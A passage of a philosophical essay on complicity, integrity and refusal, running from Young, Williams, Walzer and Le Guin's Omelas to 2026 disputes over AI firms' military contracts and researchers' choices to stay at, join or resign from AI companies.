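Nussbaum's objection is convincing. Without blame for past neglect, a homeowner could ignore the housing problem for thirty years and then be responsible only for what to do next. But her objection shows only that the homeowner is to blame for neglecting a duty, not for every family that lost its home. *Complicity in Structural Injustice*, a conference abstract, draws this distinction and concludes that people who take part in an unjust structure without working for reform usually fail in a political duty but are not complicit. If the driver ignores every union ballot about the cameras for ten years, colleagues may fairly complain about that, but they can't blame the driver for every unjust dismissal.

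Some contributions are also much easier to identify than a homeowner's. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model plays down the culpability of American voters who continued the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. Voters choose between known candidates and can know a good deal about what they are choosing.

### Structural complicity

Critics also say that Young's model gives individuals too little guidance. Aragon and Jaggar (2018), in *Agency, complicity, and the responsibility to resist structural injustice*, agree with most of the model but point out that nearly everyone has some connection with unjust global processes. A connection is a reason to ask whether a person is responsible, but it does not establish that they are. If people are responsible for everything they are connected to, no one has an urgent reason to do anything in particular.

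Their solution is the idea of structural complicity. People are structurally complicit when they act in ways that reinforce an unjust structure they take part in, whatever their intentions. They do so partly through habits of thought, feeling and behaviour they have learned from the structure.

Aragon and Jaggar use migrant domestic work as their example. In 2013, the International Labour Organization estimated that there were more than 67 million domestic workers worldwide, of whom over 11 million were migrants. Poverty at home drives many women to take jobs abroad. In richer countries, families need help because populations are ageing, public care is inadequate and men still do too little of the housework. Under sponsorship systems, a worker's right to stay in the country may depend on a single employer, and some workers can't leave without that employer's permission. Aragon and Jaggar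 consider the arrangement unjust even for a worker who has a kind employer and returns home with all her wages, because she depended on that kindness.

Aragon and Jaggar regard everyone in the domestic work industry as structurally complicit, including recruiters, employers and workers. An employer who pays well and offers flexible hours treats one worker better but doesn't change the structure. Someone who refuses to hire a domestic worker may still be responsible because of earlier involvement, may benefit from work that others pay for, and may help sustain the conditions that create the demand. Aragon and Jaggar want people to support domestic workers' unions and press for changes to visa rules, and they want men to do more of the housework. They think people need to change their own habits as well as the law, so they give private choices more weight than Young's emphasis on collective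 action might suggest.

These suggestions are more definite than Young's general advice, but most of them come from the details of the industry, not from the concept of complicity. The concept also extends the word well beyond its usual meaning. For Lepora and Goodin, an accomplice helps someone else do wrong, but here there may be no main wrongdoer to help. Aragon and Jaggar say that complicity comes in degrees and that very remote connections don't count, yet they also discourage people from trying to work out degrees of culpability. The bus driver could reasonably ask how remote a connection must be not to count.

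Young might answer that a responsibility, unlike a duty to do a specific thing, is supposed to leave people some discretion. *What is Structural Injustice?* (Jugov, 2025), a review of a recent collection, discusses a chapter in which Jude Browne defends Young differently. In one version of the torture-machine example, 50 million people each flip a switch, and each knows exactly how to stop taking part. But people who take part in racism or global capitalism may know that something is wrong without knowing what would count as stopping. The lack of clear instructions may therefore come from the injustice itself rather than from a fault in Young's theory.

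### When there are culprits after all

Recent critics have focused on the powerful people Young seems to let off too lightly. In *What Is Structural Injustice?* (edited by Browne and McKeown, 2024), the political theorist Maeve McKeown divides structural injustice into three types. In a pure case, nobody intends or can foresee the injustice, and nobody can remedy it. In an avoidable case, powerful agents can foresee the injustice and could remedy it, but don't. In a deliberate case, powerful agents keep the injustice going because they benefit from it.

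According to Jugov, McKeown thinks states could end homelessness by changing how they regulate housing. If so, Sandy's case is avoidable, and her government is to blame for more than participating in a market. In the same collection, Virginia Mantouvalou argues that British welfare law, combined with court rulings on agency work, pushes people into exploitative jobs. Jugov adds that states and political elites may have little incentive to act if nobody blames them for failing to act before.

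In *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), McKeown argues that those with the most power are the most culpable. She also says, in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, that individuals' responsibility for justice involves taking part in global civil society, which includes campaigns and other movements outside government. Her view keeps Young's shared responsibility for ordinary people but brings back blame for the few who could change the structure and won't.

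Some of AI's possible effects on work fit Young's definition well. Suppose thousands of employers each find that a language model can do some of their trainees' work, and each hires one fewer trainee. None of them wants to shut young people out of office careers, but together they might do so, while the firms' owners and senior staff gain. Jonathan Wolff, another contributor to the 2024 collection, distinguishes structural harm from structural injustice, and says that calling a harm unjust requires an identifiable reason. If the young people soon found other good jobs, the change might be painful without being unjust. If they faced years of insecurity that the government had foreseen and could have prevented, McKeown would call the injustice avoidable.

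Power can also build up without anyone planning it. People choose the chatbot their colleagues use, other companies build products on the most popular model, and graduates apply to the firm with the most computing power. Each choice is sensible, but together they can leave everyone else dependent on a few firms. That fits Young's definition if the dependence lets the firms dominate people who have no realistic alternative. But if a firm misleads a regulator to avoid stricter rules, particular people decided to do that, so the liability model is the right one.

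Long chains of contractors make culprits harder to find. *Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* argues that her approach is in many ways better suited to outsourcing, subcontracting and app-based platforms than a search for specific blameworthy acts. According to figures Young cites, the clothing retailer J.C. Penney alone had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. An AI firm might hire a contractor to recruit data labelers, and the contractor might say that the firm pays too little to allow better wages. Even so, a contractor that withholds earned wages is a culprit, and so is the firm if it knew and kept placing orders.

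The camera system on the buses could involve both kinds of responsibility. If its maker knew that it wrongly reported drivers as asleep and sold it anyway, the maker is liable to those who lost their jobs. But a court order to compensate them would not stop the bus company from buying a similar system from another maker. On Young's view, passengers who want cheap fares, councillors who award contracts to the lowest bidder, and the drivers themselves would still share responsibility for changing the conditions that make such systems attractive.

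## Integrity and the charge of keeping one's own hands clean

The engineer may accept that the AI firm will do as much harm after they resign as before, and still say that they could not have gone on doing that work. This reason rests on integrity, which means living by the commitments that make one's life one's own, and it does not depend on what the refusal achieves. Critics answer that people who refuse for this reason care more about keeping their own hands clean than about the people the institution harms.

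### George and Jim

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known examples in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), where J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism and Williams attacked it. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

George has a new doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and because his wife has to work to support the family, they have serious problems looking after their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will certainly go to another chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research faster. He is making the offer partly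 because that chemist's zeal alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he wanders into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

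Williams says utilitarians would find it obvious that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. He thinks they are wrong about George. He supposes they are probably right about Jim, but denies that the answer is obvious or that anyone could reach it just by comparing outcomes.

Williams objects to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, which holds that if I choose not to do something, knowing that a worse outcome will follow, I am responsible for that outcome even when somebody else brings it about. Williams grants that if Jim refused, he would be responsible in some sense for the twenty deaths, since the victims' relatives could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented most of them. But Jim's refusal would not make Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he claimed that Jim had left him no alternative.

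Williams then turns to the commitments people build their lives around, such as a cause, a career or another person. A utilitarian counts George's opposition to chemical weapons as one source of satisfaction among many, and expects him to set it aside whenever, given other people's plans, doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams finds this absurd when the commitment is what someone's life is about. George would have to do whatever produced the best outcome given everyone's projects, and his actions would no longer express his own convictions. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense".

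If Williams is right, people may give special weight to what they themselves do. He offers no rule for how much weight, and says that his argument does not by itself solve either case. He suggests that Jim's case might differ from George's because Jim's objection to killing people may largely be an objection to their being killed. If so, the conviction that makes Jim want to refuse also gives him a reason to accept, because nineteen more people will die in front of him if he refuses.

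### What utilitarians can reply

One utilitarian reply is that George might be so miserable in the laboratory that taking the job would do more harm than good. Williams doesn't think utilitarians can use this argument. George would be miserable because he thinks the work is wrong. If utilitarians are right that he ought to do it, his misery rests on a mistake, and they can't consistently give it much weight. Williams thinks they should give it none. Otherwise, if a large majority couldn't bear the sight of a harmless minority, their discomfort might justify removing that minority.

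Utilitarians have a stronger reply if they accept that George should take the job and ask why other people should suffer for his integrity. If the keener chemist finishes a weapon a year sooner, the people it kills will have no reason to care about George's commitments. Williams partly concedes this when he says that the captives quite properly have no interest in Jim's integrity. The reply is most convincing when refusing would cause a grave harm that is close and nearly certain. George's refusal, however, would lead to harm only if the other chemist made faster progress and somebody used the results.

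*What is 'integrity'?*, an online essay, instead replies that acting for the general good cannot threaten a utilitarian's integrity, because a utilitarian's deepest commitment is to the general good. That may be true, but George is not a utilitarian. Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, also defends utilitarianism against Williams, whose objections he considers a large part of why most philosophers reject it.

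People can also be deeply committed to bad things. The keener chemist may care as much about developing weapons as George does about abolishing them, and turning down the job might betray everything that chemist has worked for. O'Shea, in *Modern Moral Conscience*, argues that integrity is not an adequate reason to respect people's consciences unless those consciences also respond to moral reasons and to other people. George's case for refusing therefore depends not only on how strongly he feels about making chemical weapons but also on whether there is something wrong with making them.

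### Moral self-indulgence

Glover, who discussed the weapons scientist, said that someone who refuses so that evil won't come about through him may have a possessive attitude towards his own virtue. Williams took up this charge in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*.

He begins by rejecting an easy defence. People who refuse to give in to threats often say that nobody can trust hijackers or killers to keep their promises. Williams calls this "a cop-out" when people use it as a general argument, and in a case like Jim's it would not help anyway. Let p be the probability that the captain keeps his word. If he breaks it, all twenty captives die, just as they would if Jim refused:

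expected deaths if Jim shoots = (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 20) = 20 − 19p

expected deaths if Jim refuses = 20

Even if there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the captain is honest, shooting lowers the expected number of deaths from 20 to 18.1. Anyone who thinks Jim should refuse has to defend a choice with a worse expected outcome.

Williams interprets moral self-indulgence as a motive in which a person replaces a thought about what is needed with a thought about their own virtue. He compares a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts because he sees himself as a great Tristan. Acting against the general welfare for moral reasons is not enough to show this motive. A man who dies bravely doing what he wrongly takes to be his duty may be foolish, but he is not indulging himself. A utilitarian can also be self-indulgent, for example if he abandons someone who depends on him because he could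 do more good elsewhere, but really cares about his image of himself as a benefactor of humanity.

On this account, people with integrity act on whatever they care about most, and integrity is not itself a motive. George can therefore refuse the job while thinking only about what nerve gas does to people. "Not through me" doesn't express a motive either, since someone might say it out of pride or a fear of contamination, but also out of hatred for what the act would do.

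Suppose the school stops using chatbots. If the teacher objected to them because of how AI companies behave, this should be welcome news. If the teacher is slightly disappointed to no longer be the only one refusing, Glover's charge is partly true, but that wouldn't show that refusing was wrong.

Williams's answer clears many people of the charge of vanity, but the captives' relatives don't need to accuse Jim of vanity. They can say that nineteen people died because he refused, however sincere he was. A utilitarian can likewise admire George and still think he made the wrong choice. Williams doubts that this is a strong criticism. We can't want people to hate cruelty wholeheartedly and also want them to be cruel whenever cruelty would do more good. If it is good that George is the kind of person who was bound to refuse, it is unclear what calling the refusal wrong adds. But we make judgements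 like this about other good qualities. We can be glad that a friend is trusting and still think she made a mistake when she lent her rent money to a stranger.

### Dirty hands

A refusal is harder to defend when the person refusing has agreed to act for other people. The political theorist Michael Walzer examines such cases in *Political Action* (1973). Nick and de Wijze say that everyone who wrote on the subject in the following fifty years had to deal with his paper.

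In one of Walzer's examples, an honest candidate can win an important election only by making a deal with a dishonest local party boss over school construction contracts. Many of his supporters back him because they think he would never make such deals. In another example, a newly elected leader who has promised to end a colonial war learns that bombs hidden in apartment buildings will explode within a day. He orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where they are, although he believes torture is always wrong.

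Walzer thinks that both politicians may do the right thing, judged by its results, and still be guilty of a moral wrong. This is the problem of dirty hands. Utilitarians reply that a leader who made the best choice has done nothing wrong, though it may be useful for leaders to feel guilty because that makes them slower to break moral rules. Walzer answers that people who believed their guilt was merely useful would probably stop feeling it. This is a good point about the psychology of guilt, but it doesn't prove that the leader is guilty. Many people would also deny that the leader was right to order torture, in which case he is guilty simply because he did wrong. The candidate's deal is a better example because it is easier to believe that he should make it.

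Politicians face this problem more than most people because they claim to act in other people's name, rule over them and use force against them. Running for office commits the candidate to doing whatever is reasonably necessary to win. If he loses because he wouldn't talk to the party boss, his supporters can complain that he should have stayed at home. Walzer thinks the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions where we might have to do terrible things. He compares this to the legal right not to incriminate oneself.

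Suppose the bus driver became a union representative and promised the members never to accept the cameras. The company will install them whatever the union does, but it offers to have a person review every recording before it dismisses anyone. The representative should probably accept, even though that breaks the promise. Walzer prefers the view that people who break moral rules for good reasons should accept some penalty, so the representative should also admit breaking it and let the members choose someone else. A driver who never stood for the post made no promise and doesn't face this choice.

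But Walzer also wants people with scruples to hold power, because they will do wrong only when they must. If all of them use their right to stay away, worse people will rule, as Socrates warns in the *Republic*. Walzer therefore allows that good people sometimes have reasons to give up that right.

### Walking away from Omelas

In Ursula K. Le Guin's short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), the happiness of a city depends on the misery of one child. The child is nearly ten and lives in a locked basement room, sitting in its own excrement and eating half a bowl of corn meal and grease a day. If anyone took the child outside and comforted it, all the city's prosperity and beauty would end that day. Even a kind word would break the terms. The citizens learn this when they are between eight and twelve. Most are horrified, but over the years they come to think that the child is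 too damaged to enjoy freedom. A few leave the city on foot, each alone, and never come back.

Those who leave give up every benefit they received from the child's suffering and stop taking part in the society that depends on it. They sacrifice a great deal, which Williams treats as some evidence against self-indulgence. But the child is still in the basement, and they leave without organising anyone and, as far as Le Guin tells us, without explaining themselves.

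Spencer Case (2022), in *Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas"*, suggests that those who walk away may be as complicit as anyone else, because they could have freed the child. But he adds that they may have left to avoid taking part in the abuse, while thinking it unacceptable to destroy everyone's happiness. Their responsibility depends largely on whether they were right about that. If freeing the child would be wrong, leaving may be the most they can do. If they ought to free the child, they have failed it just as those who stay have, even though they no longer benefit from its misery. Marit van de Warenburg reads the story as showing that nobody has an "outside" position when a whole society is involved in violence, and that even those who leave cannot escape responsibility.

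Paul Firenze, in *'[T]hey, Like the Child, Are Not Free'*, defends the people who stay. He argues that those who leave want to live without imposing on others or being imposed on, which no human being can do. They might found a new city without a suffering child, but the child in the old one would still suffer. Those who stay admit that their happiness depends on someone else's misery, and knowing this makes them kinder to one another. Firenze's main criticism is that those who leave have no plan to help the child. He thinks help could come only from within the city, if the citizens one day realised that they had made the terms themselves.

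This gives the citizens credit for something they have not done. Nobody in the story is trying to change the terms, and most people have found reasons to stop being upset about them. Being well placed to help the child matters little if they never try. The terms also govern the harvest and the weather, so it is hard to believe the citizens could change them by agreement.

N. K. Jemisin replied to Le Guin in the magazine Lightspeed with another story, *The Ones Who Stay and Fight*. Her city, Um-Helat, is rich and peaceful, and everyone in it matters equally. Some citizens secretly listen to broadcasts from our world and pick up the idea that some people matter less than others. Officials called social workers kill a man for spreading it. His young daughter swears revenge, and the social workers offer to look after her and train her to join them. At the end, the narrator urges the reader not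 to walk away from Omelas and says that unless we also fight for the child, "walking away is meaningless."

Jemisin's narrator is persuasive about what those who leave still owe the child. But calling their leaving "meaningless" is too strong, since someone who stops living off a child's misery has changed something, even if it doesn't help the child. The story also makes it hard to feel comfortable about fighting. The social workers literally have dirty hands, and a reader may reasonably doubt that killing a man for sharing forbidden ideas is much better than locking up a child.

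An essay in *Blood Knife* argues that some replies to Le Guin avoid her real challenge, which is to ask who suffers for our own happiness. These replies simply propose to keep the good things about Omelas and fix the bad ones. This is a fair defence of the story, but it also limits how far the story applies to real institutions, because Le Guin rules out reform from the start. A government can make an AI firm pay its data labelers properly without destroying everyone else's prosperity, so people who object to the firm have more choices than the citizens of Omelas.

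### If nobody can be pure

In *Against Purity* (2016), the philosopher Alexis Shotwell agrees that nobody can avoid all complicity. Shotwell adds that trying to stay pure is hopeless, and that it is also bad politics because it directs attention to one's own record and away from what people could change together.

Refusing can still have a point because, as Lepora and Goodin point out, some people can be more complicit than others even if everyone is complicit. Shotwell doesn't recommend indifference to harm either. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, but driving drunk is much worse than driving sober. The teacher can't avoid every connection with the AI industry, but can have good reason to avoid the larger ones. Shotwell's argument is a better objection to someone who has no time for union meetings because they spend every weekend checking which apps contain a language model than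 it is to the teacher.

People also don't have to be pure before they can criticise others. The legal scholars Nicolas Cornell and Amy Sepinwall argue that being involved in a wrong, even unwillingly, can undermine a person's standing to blame others for it. The philosopher Kyle Fritz replies in *The Overweighted Integrity Problem* (2025) that almost everyone would then lose the right to criticise polluters, or a war that their taxes help to pay for. On one common view, people lose this right when their conduct shows that they aren't committed to the principle they appeal to. Paying a compulsory tax doesn't show a lack of commitment, especially if the taxpayer also protests against the war. The bus driver can therefore criticise the welfare office's AI system even though the driver's taxes helped to buy it.

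### When other people pay for a refusal

Fritz mainly examines what happens when the law protects integrity too much. In his opening example, Tamesha Means was eighteen weeks pregnant when her amniotic sac ruptured. The only hospital in her Michigan county was Catholic. The fetus could not survive, and an abortion would have been the safest treatment, but the staff told her neither of these things. They gave her two Tylenol and sent her home. She came back twice, bleeding and in severe pain, and the hospital treated her only when she went into labour. State law required hospitals to disclose only "morally legitimate alternatives", which protected the hospital from malpractice claims.

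Fritz calls this complicity refusal, which means refusing any involvement in a procedure one objects to. Other examples include an ambulance worker who would not drive a patient to an abortion clinic and a clerk who would not type admission forms. Fritz accepts that integrity is valuable and may justify letting a doctor refuse to perform a procedure if other doctors are available and the burden on patients is small. But he argues that other reasons can outweigh integrity. When staff won't even tell patients about a treatment, patients can lose their health and their chance to make an informed decision.

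He also thinks that indirect involvement threatens integrity less than direct involvement does. He suspects that nearly all people, if they had to choose, would rather play a minor part in something they thought wrong than do it themselves. In response to the objection that complicity refusals may be too rare to matter, Fritz cites a survey-based estimate that more than 40 million Americans may have doctors who don't feel obliged to tell them about treatments the doctors object to.

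Fritz is writing about the law on health care, but his comparison also applies to the teacher. Marking essays by hand uses some of the teacher's free time and takes nothing from the pupils. But suppose a pupil with poor sight asks whether anything could read worksheets aloud, and the teacher keeps quiet about the school's AI reading tool to have nothing to do with the companies. The teacher would avoid a very small part in what those companies do, but the pupil would lose help the school had already paid for. A teacher who objects to the tool should still tell the pupil about it, and could let a colleague set it up.

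Integrity can therefore permit people to refuse, provided that refusing doesn't impose too much on others and they haven't taken on a role that requires them to act. It doesn't oblige everyone with the same convictions to refuse. Another chemist who hated chemical weapons could take George's job to keep it from the keener man without being a hypocrite.

Even if George is permitted to refuse the job, he may still owe something more. He now knows that a laboratory is about to hire someone whose zeal alarms even a colleague in the field. If he wants to rid the world of chemical weapons, and not just to have no part in making them, he has his own reasons to do something about the hire.

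## Leaving or staying: AI researchers in 2025 and 2026

Williams's George had to choose between taking a job and refusing it. People who already work for an AI company can also stay and try to change what it does. In 2026 some of them tried this and others resigned. Some objected to military contracts, others to the danger that AI might kill everyone.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* grew out of a puzzle about why the Nigerian railways did not improve when trucks competed with them for freight. Hirschman argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch to trucks. The managers hardly suffered, because the state covered the railways' losses.

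Voice usually takes more effort than exit, so people who can leave easily may never speak up. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that keeps members from leaving as soon as they are dissatisfied. A loyal member may complain a lot, and managers have more reason to listen if they believe the member would eventually leave.

Hirschman also described how staying can fail. Some officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration doubted the Vietnam War, and their colleagues treated them as official dissenters. This made their objections predictable and easy to discount. By accepting the role, they also gave up their strongest means of influence, the threat to resign.

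Yet he thought there was a case for staying in an organisation that produces "public evils", which affect people whether or not they belong to it. Members who leave will still suffer the harm, and may fear that it will get worse without them. An engineer who thinks their AI firm is endangering everyone is in this position, because resigning does not make them any safer.

### The Pentagon's terms

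In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Defense Department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold to the department, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates of the dispute from a court opinion. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses, and it refused on February 26. On March 3, he determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

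In this case a whole company refused, and the Pentagon soon replaced it. OpenAI announced its own deal on the day Hegseth's deadline expired. It said the deal protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. This outcome fits the expectation of Glover's weapons scientist that somebody else would take the job.

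How the courts treat Anthropic's refusal could still affect what other suppliers dare to refuse. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case, finding that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge did not think the law treats a supplier as such a risk for openly enforcing its own terms.

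On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, written on November 20, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree. Other companies will have less reason to fear punishment for setting limits if Anthropic wins, and more if it loses.

Suppliers may also find it harder to change their minds later. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred them from disabling or modifying a model the armed forces depend on unless the government approves. A company with objections therefore has good reason to raise them before it signs.

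### A campaign inside Google

Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigned in 2026 and published a long account of his reasons. After federal officers killed at least two people in January, he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies of the Department of Homeland Security and began campaigning for the company to stop. He wrote to three senior executives, but by his account none of them replied.

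When Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February, Turner set out to keep Google from accepting the terms Anthropic had refused. He argued that "lawful" uses would include autonomous weapons, and also mass surveillance with AI, because legislators had not written surveillance laws with AI in mind.

Turner thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but would care about losing a few people who were hard to replace. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. In 2018, Dean had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

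In late February, Turner and a few friends collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed certain red lines. "We love working at Google and want to be proud of our work," the employees wrote, which is loyalty in Hirschman's sense. Many of them objected to warrantless surveillance of anyone, but they asked only for limits that protected Americans because they thought a smaller request was more likely to succeed. Turner later regretted making that concession before negotiations began.

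In March, AI researchers at competing companies signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Turner signed it and says he recruited 8 of the 18 signatories from Google DeepMind. He also approached Dean, who signed publicly.

Turner then used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal on military contracts. It would have required appropriate human control over each use of force and barred the use of Google's AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff would have advised Dean and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The executives could have overruled it, but a yearly report to Google's AI staff would have disclosed any such decision.

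Turner discussed the plan with Dean over lunch on March 17 and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On April 1 Turner wrote to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner says they referred him to their subordinates and never gave him an evaluation.

In April, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI contracts. Turner thought the letter drew the line in the wrong place but signed it because it was better than no line. At the end of the month, news outlets reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto the government's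 lawful operational decisions.

After that, Turner found he could no longer do his job, and he left without another one to go to. He knew of only one other person who left over the deal, a director who worked on Android phone security.

### What the campaign achieved

The New York Times reported on the petition, the signatures on the brief are public, and news outlets reported the contract's terms. But Turner is the only source for the unanswered emails, the lunch, the fate of his proposal, and the assurances he says senior managers gave him that Google would not sign. He does not quote anyone's private words without permission, and he advises readers to take into account that they cannot check what he says about private conversations.

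The clearest sign that speaking up from inside had some effect is a March 18 Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered that it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after its staff protested. A former official said the Google signatures on Anthropic's brief had added to their concern.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that ban in February 2025, but the protest still made Pentagon officials nervous a year later.

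Their reluctance did not last, and Google signed the contract within about six weeks of the Times report. Turner thinks the contract contains no binding limits. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he believes such a threat would have won at least one binding term. This is weak evidence, because a threat to resign can fail and nobody outside the company knows what Dean told Pichai.

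Internal objections did stop a smaller project. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg reported that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, though the company officially cited a lack of resources. Those reviewers knew what the technology was for. But if a contract allows any lawful use and the uses are secret, reviewers may never learn of the use they would have objected to.

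Employees who want to stop a project may also do better if they can show that it is illegal, too expensive or unlikely to work, rather than relying on ethical arguments alone. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems, using published sources, a database of incidents and a survey of practitioners. Ethical concerns are only one of the six groups of reasons they identify. Organisations also abandon systems because of cost, legal risk, technical problems or a change of priorities, and resistance from employees is one of many pressures.

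### A seat at the table

Hassabis has defended staying inside Google to influence it. DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that its technology would not serve military purposes. They later sought a more independent legal structure, but Google refused. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about his career, Hassabis says that even a company with a governance board could not rely on it to make the right decision in a crisis. He also thinks that strict limits set years in advance will probably be in the wrong places. He decided instead to earn the trust of Google's leaders so that he could help decide safety questions when they came up.

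Hassabis has also defended military work, telling an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and democratic values were not guaranteed to win, so AI companies needed to work with governments. In his view, Google's basic principle has not changed, since the benefits of any project must still substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

Turner replies that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. He points out that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that removed the ban on weapons. He also argues that someone with a seat at the table faces the same pressures as a governance board, plus the pressure to protect shares and friendships, and that outsiders can't see how that person responds. If the seat were worth as much as Hassabis thinks, Turner would expect to see evidence of that in the Pentagon contract.

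One contract isn't enough to judge whether Hassabis's position is worth keeping. He may have prevented worse decisions that nobody outside Google has heard about. But the officials who told Arendt's generation that they had stayed to prevent worse could make the same claim. People who defend staying on these grounds should be able to name some decisions they changed, at least once it is safe.

Hassabis also signed the 2018 pledge. Turner thinks signatories who work for Google should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold to it, or quit. Asking them for an explanation is reasonable, because they made a public promise that other employees did not. It is less clear that they have broken it, because supplying a general-purpose model that the military might use in weapons is less direct than building a weapon. Lepora and Goodin would still count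 supplying the model as a contribution if the suppliers could foresee the use.

### Joining a company one considers dangerous

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic decide what character and values Claude should have. He believes there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future. He also thinks Anthropic might play an important part in this, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

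He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He thinks the AI industry would probably be worse without Anthropic, so he believes the company probably does more good than harm. But he is not certain, and he does not treat that question as decisive. He thinks he may be right to work there if his own work does good, even if the company as a whole does harm.

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is that somebody else might build it anyway. This is the weapons scientist's defence again, but Carlsmith also wants enforceable limits that would stop every company from building superintelligence until scientists know much more about safety. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if other companies continue.

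He is open about what joining may cost:

- **Restricted speech.** Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, but he expects some informal pressure.
- **Distorted views.** His colleagues may influence what he believes, and a salary and shares could make him less willing to harm the company's business. He plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave.
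- **Signalled endorsement.** People may trust Anthropic more because he works there. He published his disagreements with the company partly to prevent this.

He also admits that he is adding to the concentration of safety researchers at one company. If he can't do the public writing he wants, he will regard that as a strong reason to leave.

Carlsmith is right to separate his own effect from the company's, but his effect includes more than the results of his work. Suppose a safety researcher's findings prevent 3 units of harm, but the researcher's reputation helps the company recruit engineers and reassure legislators, which causes 4 units of harm. Joining then makes things worse by 1 unit, even though the research is valuable.

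Critics who tell safety-minded people not to join AI companies say that safety research helps the companies sell more capable products, and that a reputation for safety attracts idealistic recruits and wins over politicians. They add that managers can move staff to work they never signed up for, and that it is hard to keep one's judgement while working long hours among well-paid colleagues. Some also accuse Anthropic's leaders of quietly dropping earlier commitments. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that in February 2026 the company abandoned a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it had set itself.

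Others answer that AI companies would be more dangerous if nobody in them worried about the risks. Engineers may take the risks more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who does, and insiders can expose reckless conduct that outsiders never see. One critic responds that this matters only if somebody speaks out. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers a job at an AI company the best step for some people.

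Nobody has measured these effects, so it is hard to be confident either way. One critic suggests that employees write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. Carlsmith's condition about his writing is specific enough for this, but his other condition, that he will leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake, is much easier to put off.

Kutz would say that someone who helps to shape Claude intentionally takes part in Anthropic's project, and so is accountable for harm the project does even if their own work reduced that harm. Lepora and Goodin would agree that Carlsmith may be complicit, but would allow that taking part could be the right choice.

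### Resigning in public

Several researchers have resigned from AI companies with public warnings, and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how far the warnings spread. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post about the company's neglect of safety drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and his warning drew about 1 million views in two days. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and his post passed 100 million views within days.

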